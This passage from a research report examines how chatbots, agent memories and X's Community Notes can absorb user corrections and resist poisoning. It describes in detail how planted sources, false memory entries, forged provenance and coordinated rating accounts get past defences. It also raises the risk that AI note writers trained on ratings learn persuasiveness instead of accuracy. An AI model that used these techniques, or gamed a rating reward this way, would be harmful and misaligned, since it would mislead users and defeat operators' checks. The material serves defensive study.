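The last check applies to claims that the conflict check has held back. If a trusted source states the same answer, the model learns the claim without asking the judge. The table shows the results when the simulated judge was right 90% of the time and half the claims had a trusted source.

| Checks after surprise | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
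|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and conflict check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Judge, conflict check and sources | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

The source check recovered many of the updates that the conflict check had blocked. It let in no lies, but only because the experiment assumed that nobody could plant a false source.

The researchers then let attackers plant matching sources for some of their lies about known facts. When 10% of these lies had planted sources, lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. At 30%, they rose to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. If the increase between those two results is linear, the full system becomes worse than the judge alone once about 14% of the lies have planted sources. An operator could also require the judge's approval, but the real judges would then reject most of the updates that the source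 check is meant to let through.

Planting a source may be easy in the kind of attack considered here. A group that wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim about a small company can publish web pages that support the claim. Reddit users did much the same with the invented story that DuckDuckGo's search assistant repeated.

### Where a memory came from

Operators who store corrections as text, without changing the weights, must also decide which ones to accept. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false memories to an AI agent's store, for example that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. They made up 1.2% of the store, but accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter had caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in other text, but it blocked none of these memories, which contained wrong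 facts but no instructions.

Other defences rely on provenance, meaning a record of where an entry came from. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that share memories. Its system, CURATOR, scores each entry by its expected usefulness minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The harm estimate includes the entry's origin, how often it has been reinforced, and how closely it resembles an injected instruction. This scoring cut the success rate of injected entries from 75% to zero, but the rate returned to 75% when the provenance part was removed, because attackers write their entries to look useful. When attackers forged the origin, up to 30% of attacks succeeded. Plain false statements of the kind Karunanidhi used might also succeed more often, since they don't resemble instructions.

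Provenance can also block the truth. Karunanidhi's system ranked memories by a weighted sum of trust and similarity to the question. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{w_t\,\Delta}{w_s}$$

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity, and Δ = 0.7 is the difference in trust. The default weights, 0.15 and 0.60, gave a margin of 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and gained 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.54 and accuracy under attack to 48%. But when the true evidence came from an untrusted channel and nobody was attacking, the same weights cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

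*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Its system scores each statement's channel and wording, and uses the lower score as the statement's reliability. Wording alone is a poor guide, because confidently phrased lies scored 0.96. With the channel's score as a ceiling, 50 false statements failed to displace a belief that rested on four trusted statements. However, accuracy on true corrections fell from 100% to 54% when they came through a low-trust channel.

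The update formula explains both results. If two values compete, each statement in favour of one multiplies its odds by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2 that factor is a quarter, so every statement from the channel lowers the odds of the value it supports. This makes a lie less likely after fifty repetitions, but it also makes the truth less likely after a true correction. If the system applies the formula literally, attackers can discredit a fact by repeating it through a channel the operator distrusts.

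Attackers can also disguise where a statement came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways: the agent summarises the text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted entries appear to confirm one another. Louck's defence records each entry's origin when it first arrives and labels anything derived from an untrusted entry as untrusted too. Before acting on an untrusted entry, the agent needs confirmation from two independent trusted parties or fresh permission from the user. In Louck's tests this stopped every attack, including disguised ones that had succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. But the guarantee covers actions such as payments, not the biased answers that someone poisoning a chatbot usually wants.

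Provenance has a more basic weakness on a public chatbot, where honest users and attackers submit corrections through the same channel. The operator would have to tell them apart by account history, which attackers can build up or buy.

### Changed preferences and planted ones

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies an assistant that remembers one user's preferences. When a new statement contradicts an old one, the user may have changed their mind, mean it only for one project, or be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the statement in a document the assistant read.

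Hossain and colleagues first proved a limit on simple rules. Consider any rule that sees only how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new statement came through. Its two error rates satisfy

$$P(\text{accept a planted change})+P(\text{reject a real change})\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

against the worst attacker, where δ measures how well the two kinds of change can be told apart from those two facts alone. It is 0 if attackers can imitate real changes perfectly and 1 if the two never look alike. The proof rests on the fact that the rule's chance of accepting can differ by at most δ between the two kinds. If δ is 0.2, for instance, a rule that accepts 90% of real changes will also accept at least about 70% of the best imitations. As with the earlier limits on aggregation rules, no cleverer use of the same information can do better.

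CAPTURE therefore uses the whole history of the conversation. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, restrict a preference to one setting, replace it, or quarantine the new statement until something confirms it. If the uncertainty is too high, it prompts the user to clarify.

In tests with simulated users, attacks on an assistant using CAPTURE succeeded 11.5% of the time, and the assistant followed 83.5% of real changes. With a simpler filter that accepted changes only from the user's own channel, 20.0% of attacks succeeded and the assistant followed 74.1% of real changes. When users unknowingly pasted an attacker's text into the conversation, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the simpler filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE. But attackers who had CAPTURE's weights and searched for effective wording succeeded 24.7% of the time, about as often as against the simpler filter (22.1%).

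Asking the user gets around the limit by obtaining new information, and it works because users are the authorities on their own preferences. For most facts, the operator of a shared model has no comparable authority to ask. An attacker who is asked about a false correction will confirm it.

### What checking content cannot settle

Content checks compare a correction with an outside source, but no source can establish matters of taste, such as who the greatest tennis player is or how long an email should be. A judge model can still assess such corrections, but its verdict would reflect its training rather than the users' preferences. An operator can avoid the problem by storing each person's tastes separately, as CAPTURE does, but must choose a single default for everyone else.

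Corrections about recent events are also hard to check because the first people to report a change may have no published source. The judges in Metales and Grabenheinrich's tests accepted none of the true new facts that lacked one. An operator can hold unsourced claims until a source appears, which protects the model but delays the corrections that users have most reason to send.

The check does the most harm when the judge rejects true corrections. Suppose a service receives 1,000 true updates with sources and 100 lies about known facts. At phi4's rates, the judge would block 94 of the lies and 700 of the true updates. The conflict check has the same bias, because it favors whatever the original model learned, including its mistakes. A judge trained on similar text will probably share many of those mistakes, which are the ones that users are needed to correct.

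In the earlier example of the pharmacists who spot a harmful dose, a judge that checks the drug's label could accept their correction over the mistaken majority's view. But if the label had changed since the judge was trained, the judge might reject the correction even when given the new label.

For claims without a source, Metales and Grabenheinrich propose waiting for enough independent confirmations, and counting separate lines of evidence instead of copies of the same report. They have not tested this. It would bring back the problem of fake accounts, since the operator would have to work out which of the people confirming a claim are independent.

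## A live system that combines user corrections: Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it has support from people whose past ratings usually disagree. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar ones.

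X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can study how a large system combines corrections from a public that may be hostile. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people had given 184 million ratings by December 2025. The ratings decide which notes appear, and X now also uses them to train a language model that writes notes.

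### A score for agreement across viewpoints

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the scoring model. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously user u rates notes, and i_n is the note's score. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually reflects political orientation. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so it accounts for the support a note gets from users who share its viewpoint, and i_n reflects the support that remains.

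Let e_un be the gap between the actual rating and the predicted one. The software chooses all these numbers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}}\Big[e_{un}^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2)+0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)\Big]$$

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 and 0.03. Because viewpoints carry the smaller penalty, the software attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. X's basic rule is to show a note if i_n exceeds 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

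Suppose 100 equally generous people rate a note, with viewpoints of either +0.5 or −0.5, and μ is 0.17, its value on the real data. If we hold those numbers fixed and solve for the note's two, we get:

| Ratings | Approval | Score i_n | Viewpoint f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at +0.5, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| 90 at +0.5 "helpful", 10 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 90% | 0.32 | 0.91 | No |
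| 50 on each side, 35 of each "helpful" and 15 "not helpful" | 70% | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |

The note with 70% approval passes because its support comes equally from both sides. In the second case, no number of additional "helpful" votes from people at +0.5 can raise the score above 0.35. All three notes would have passed under a plain average or a median.

The model represents disagreement along only one dimension. Selvam and colleagues explain that with more dimensions, it might start to measure agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or tone, which is little evidence of whether a note is right.

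### Earned rights and checks for coordination

To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New contributors can only rate notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes how their "rating impact" rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. They can write notes once their rating impact reaches five.

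Community Notes also counts a new rater's ratings only once they have made at least ten, and it filters out contributors whose helpfulness scores are too low (*Contributor Scores*, programme documentation). In the version Truong and colleagues studied, at least two thirds of a person's ratings had to match the outcomes. This rule works against careless trolls, but it also penalises honest experts who often disagree with the result, and attackers can pass by voting for whatever seems likely to win.

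After accounting for viewpoint, the model gives every qualifying rater equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving better raters more weight, partly to make manipulation harder.

Other safeguards look at the pattern of votes. X waits at least 30 minutes before showing a note, and up to 180 if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. In March 2025, Community Notes added sudden bursts of ratings to that model's signals. A May 2025 update, covered in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), extended X's detection of coordinated contributors. According to X's statement, quoted by Social Media Today, the software stops ratings with anomalous correlations from helping a note achieve helpful status. The statement does not mention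 coordinated votes to remove a note.

Selvam and colleagues list further checks. X recomputes each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if the new score is too low, the note must gather more ratings. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

### Campaigns against visible notes

The best-documented campaigns tried to remove notes, which the scoring rule makes easier than getting one shown. Suppose the successful note in the table had only 20 ratings, ten from each side, with the same 70% approval. Three more "not helpful" votes from one side would lower its score from 0.46 to 0.39, below the threshold. The attackers don't need to imitate anyone, because a note needs agreement from both sides and either side can withhold it.

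Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They focused on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. The posts lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual.

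This observation of a live system shows that such groups exist and get past the entry requirements. It is weaker evidence that the five accounts caused the losses, because other Conservative supporters presumably also saw and disliked the same notes, and some of the group's objections were correct.

In a second case, a note on a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra earned helpful status about three hours after it appeared. The account then openly asked the 160,000 or more subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and within about a day the note had lost its status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. Nobody knows how many subscribers were eligible to vote or did so.

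A few very active people can also sway the results without coordinating. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. They then reran X's published algorithm on the real data and found that removing a few dozen of the most active raters could change which notes appeared. They observed the concentration of ratings directly, but the effect on notes comes from a simulation that assumes everyone else votes exactly as before. The findings don't show that these raters act in bad faith.

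### Simulated raters who suppress good notes

On the real platform, nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, gave each note a true helpfulness score, and ran X's algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings. They matched the number of ratings per person and per note to the real data.

Some of the simulated raters reversed their votes on notes that deserved to appear. When these raters chose notes regardless of viewpoint, only unhelpful notes appeared once the raters made up about 12% of the population. The reputation filter removed most bad raters while they were few, but above 12% they shifted the consensus that the filter used as its standard. Ju and colleagues' filters failed against gaslight trolls for much the same reason.

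A coordinated group needed about 20% to suppress notes from only one side. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, the group needed as little as 5%.

Five percent of the whole programme would be about 65,000 people, far more than in any documented campaign. But the simulation spread bad raters randomly over all notes, so their share of the raters on each note was about the same as their share overall. A real group can choose which notes to rate. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 5% of those is about five accounts. A group that small could not corrupt the reputation filter for the whole programme, so it might need a larger share of the votes on its chosen notes than the simulation suggests.

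### Attackers who imitate both sides

A bad note needs support from both sides to be shown, but one group can supply it by running accounts that appear to disagree. The software infers a person's viewpoint entirely from their past ratings, so an attacker can choose a viewpoint for each account, predict how someone with that viewpoint would rate each existing note, and vote accordingly. Once the accounts appear to hold a range of viewpoints, the attacker uses them all to rate the target note as helpful.

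The note with 90% approval in the table failed because all its support came from one side. Four extra accounts with a viewpoint of −0.5 that vote "helpful" raise its score from 0.32 to 0.41. Thirteen such accounts are enough to also bring the note's viewpoint within the limit of 0.5.

Selvam and colleagues tested both steps on a copy of the real data from January 2025. They trained a small model to predict a note's score and viewpoint from its text. They had 100 simulated accounts each rate 100 notes based on those predictions, and the scoring software placed the accounts at viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold.

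Among notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, fewer than ten ratings would be enough to move up to 10.7% across the 0.40 threshold if viewpoints can range from −1 to 1. The figure is 7.0% if viewpoints are limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached. Notes nearer the threshold are much easier to move, so the figures rise to 31.6% and 27.2% among all notes below 0.40.

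The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten people at −0.5 all rate a note as helpful, which gives it a score of 0.35. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the score rises to 0.58. With everyone else fixed, the software fits a line through the ratings, plotted against viewpoint, and the score is the line's height at viewpoint zero. The low rating at −1 makes the line slope upwards, so it is higher at zero. The rule requiring four "helpful" votes from each side would stop this particular note.

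Selvam and colleagues estimate that moving one note costs $30.50, which covers ten accounts at $3 a month and 50 cents of labour. That is more than the few cents mentioned earlier for a throwaway phone number, because X accepts only trusted carriers, but a company or a political campaign could easily afford it.

These results come from simulations of the core formula alone, without X's other safeguards. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X. They expect the detection of correlated raters to catch accounts that attack many notes together, which suggests that a group targeting a single note would be harder to detect. Requiring support from both sides adds little protection, since the imitators already supply it.

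X's new defence recomputes a note's score using only ratings that X solicited from contributors. If this score differs too much from the full one, the note stays hidden. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of solicited votes, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. X has deployed the check, but the paper does not report how well it works against live attacks.

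### Useful notes that never appear

Most notes stay hidden. In the January 2025 data, 7.9% of notes had helpful status, 4.0% had been rated not helpful, and 88.1% still lacked enough ratings or agreement. It is harder to determine what share of the hidden notes are useful, because many should stay hidden.

A study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed one. In their simulations, with only honest raters, the algorithm usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The first figure counts real posts and the second counts simulated notes, but both suggest that the system fails to show many good notes even when nobody attacks it.

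Too few ratings seem to be a major reason the algorithm misses helpful notes. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, although that test also used a narrower range of note quality. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the real platform, a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer.

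The notes that do appear seem to be reliable, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. The rule therefore seems to keep out errors but also to leave many posts uncorrected.

### AI writers trained on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), by researchers and X staff, proposes using the ratings to train language models to write notes. It calls the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The software would combine these predictions into an expected score i_n and train the note-writing model to raise it. Only people would rate the finished notes.

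This design should make it harder for one faction to steer the model than it is under ordinary preference tuning, which rewards whatever most raters like. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way to write notes might learn to make them persuasive instead of accurate, or bland enough to offend nobody. Too many AI notes could also exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. In an early outside test, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) found that 13% of their AI writer's notes earned helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes, though the AI notes tended to arrive later and so gathered fewer ratings.

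Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six that dominate. Miller and colleagues describe X's own system, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while using only 22% of all ratings.

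The Community Writer learns from ratings in several ways. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, X's language model, trained further on Community Notes data. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will earn helpful status and rejects weak ones. Another check compares each draft with 200 recent notes by the same system, half of them successful and half rejected or deleted. A small statistical model tracks incoming votes and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

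Community Notes is therefore an example of the feedback loop described at the start of the report. Miller and colleagues do not say whether the training follows Li and colleagues' design, how often X repeats it, or whether X removes suspicious ratings first. They also measure success by the ratings, so we cannot tell from their results whether the writer has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

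The faster parts of the loop may be easier to attack than the training. The deletion model can remove a note after three ratings if it is confident enough, and applies its normal standard from the fifth rating. A few accounts that appear to hold different viewpoints might get a true note deleted by rating it early, before most people have seen it. The note could then join the list of recent failures, which might lead the system to reject similar drafts. Deletions also count against an AI writer's quota, which falls from 500 notes a day to 50 if the writer's success rate drops from 20% to 10%. Nobody has published a test of such an attack.

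### What carries over to a chatbot

Community Notes works because many people rate the same notes, which lets the software learn who usually disagrees with whom. Chatbot users rarely rate the same answers. Even if an operator grouped all the answers making the same claim, the chatbot would have to make that claim about 10,000 times to collect ten hearts, at the rate of one heart per thousand messages in Meta's study.

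Mistakes also have different consequences on X and in a chatbot. When raters disagree, X shows no note and leaves the post as it was. A chatbot still has to answer the question, so if a correction is withheld, it repeats its old answer, which may be false. Each decision on X affects one note, apart from its influence on the AI writers, whereas a correction that changes a chatbot's weights can alter its answers on other subjects.

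Requiring agreement between people with opposing viewpoints is a poor safeguard against many of the claims a poisoner would choose. The left and right have no settled positions on a small company's finances, so their agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true. Attackers could use accounts with ordinary political histories and would not have to imitate other users.

Asking a random sample of users may be more useful to a chatbot operator. In the earlier example, attackers made up 1% of users but 71% of those who corrected one topic. If the operator picked 100 users at random and asked them all about the same claim, on average only one would be an attacker. But most of the other 99 would know nothing about a small company's accounts or the right dose of a drug. The operator would have to show them evidence they could judge, and enough of them would have to read it.
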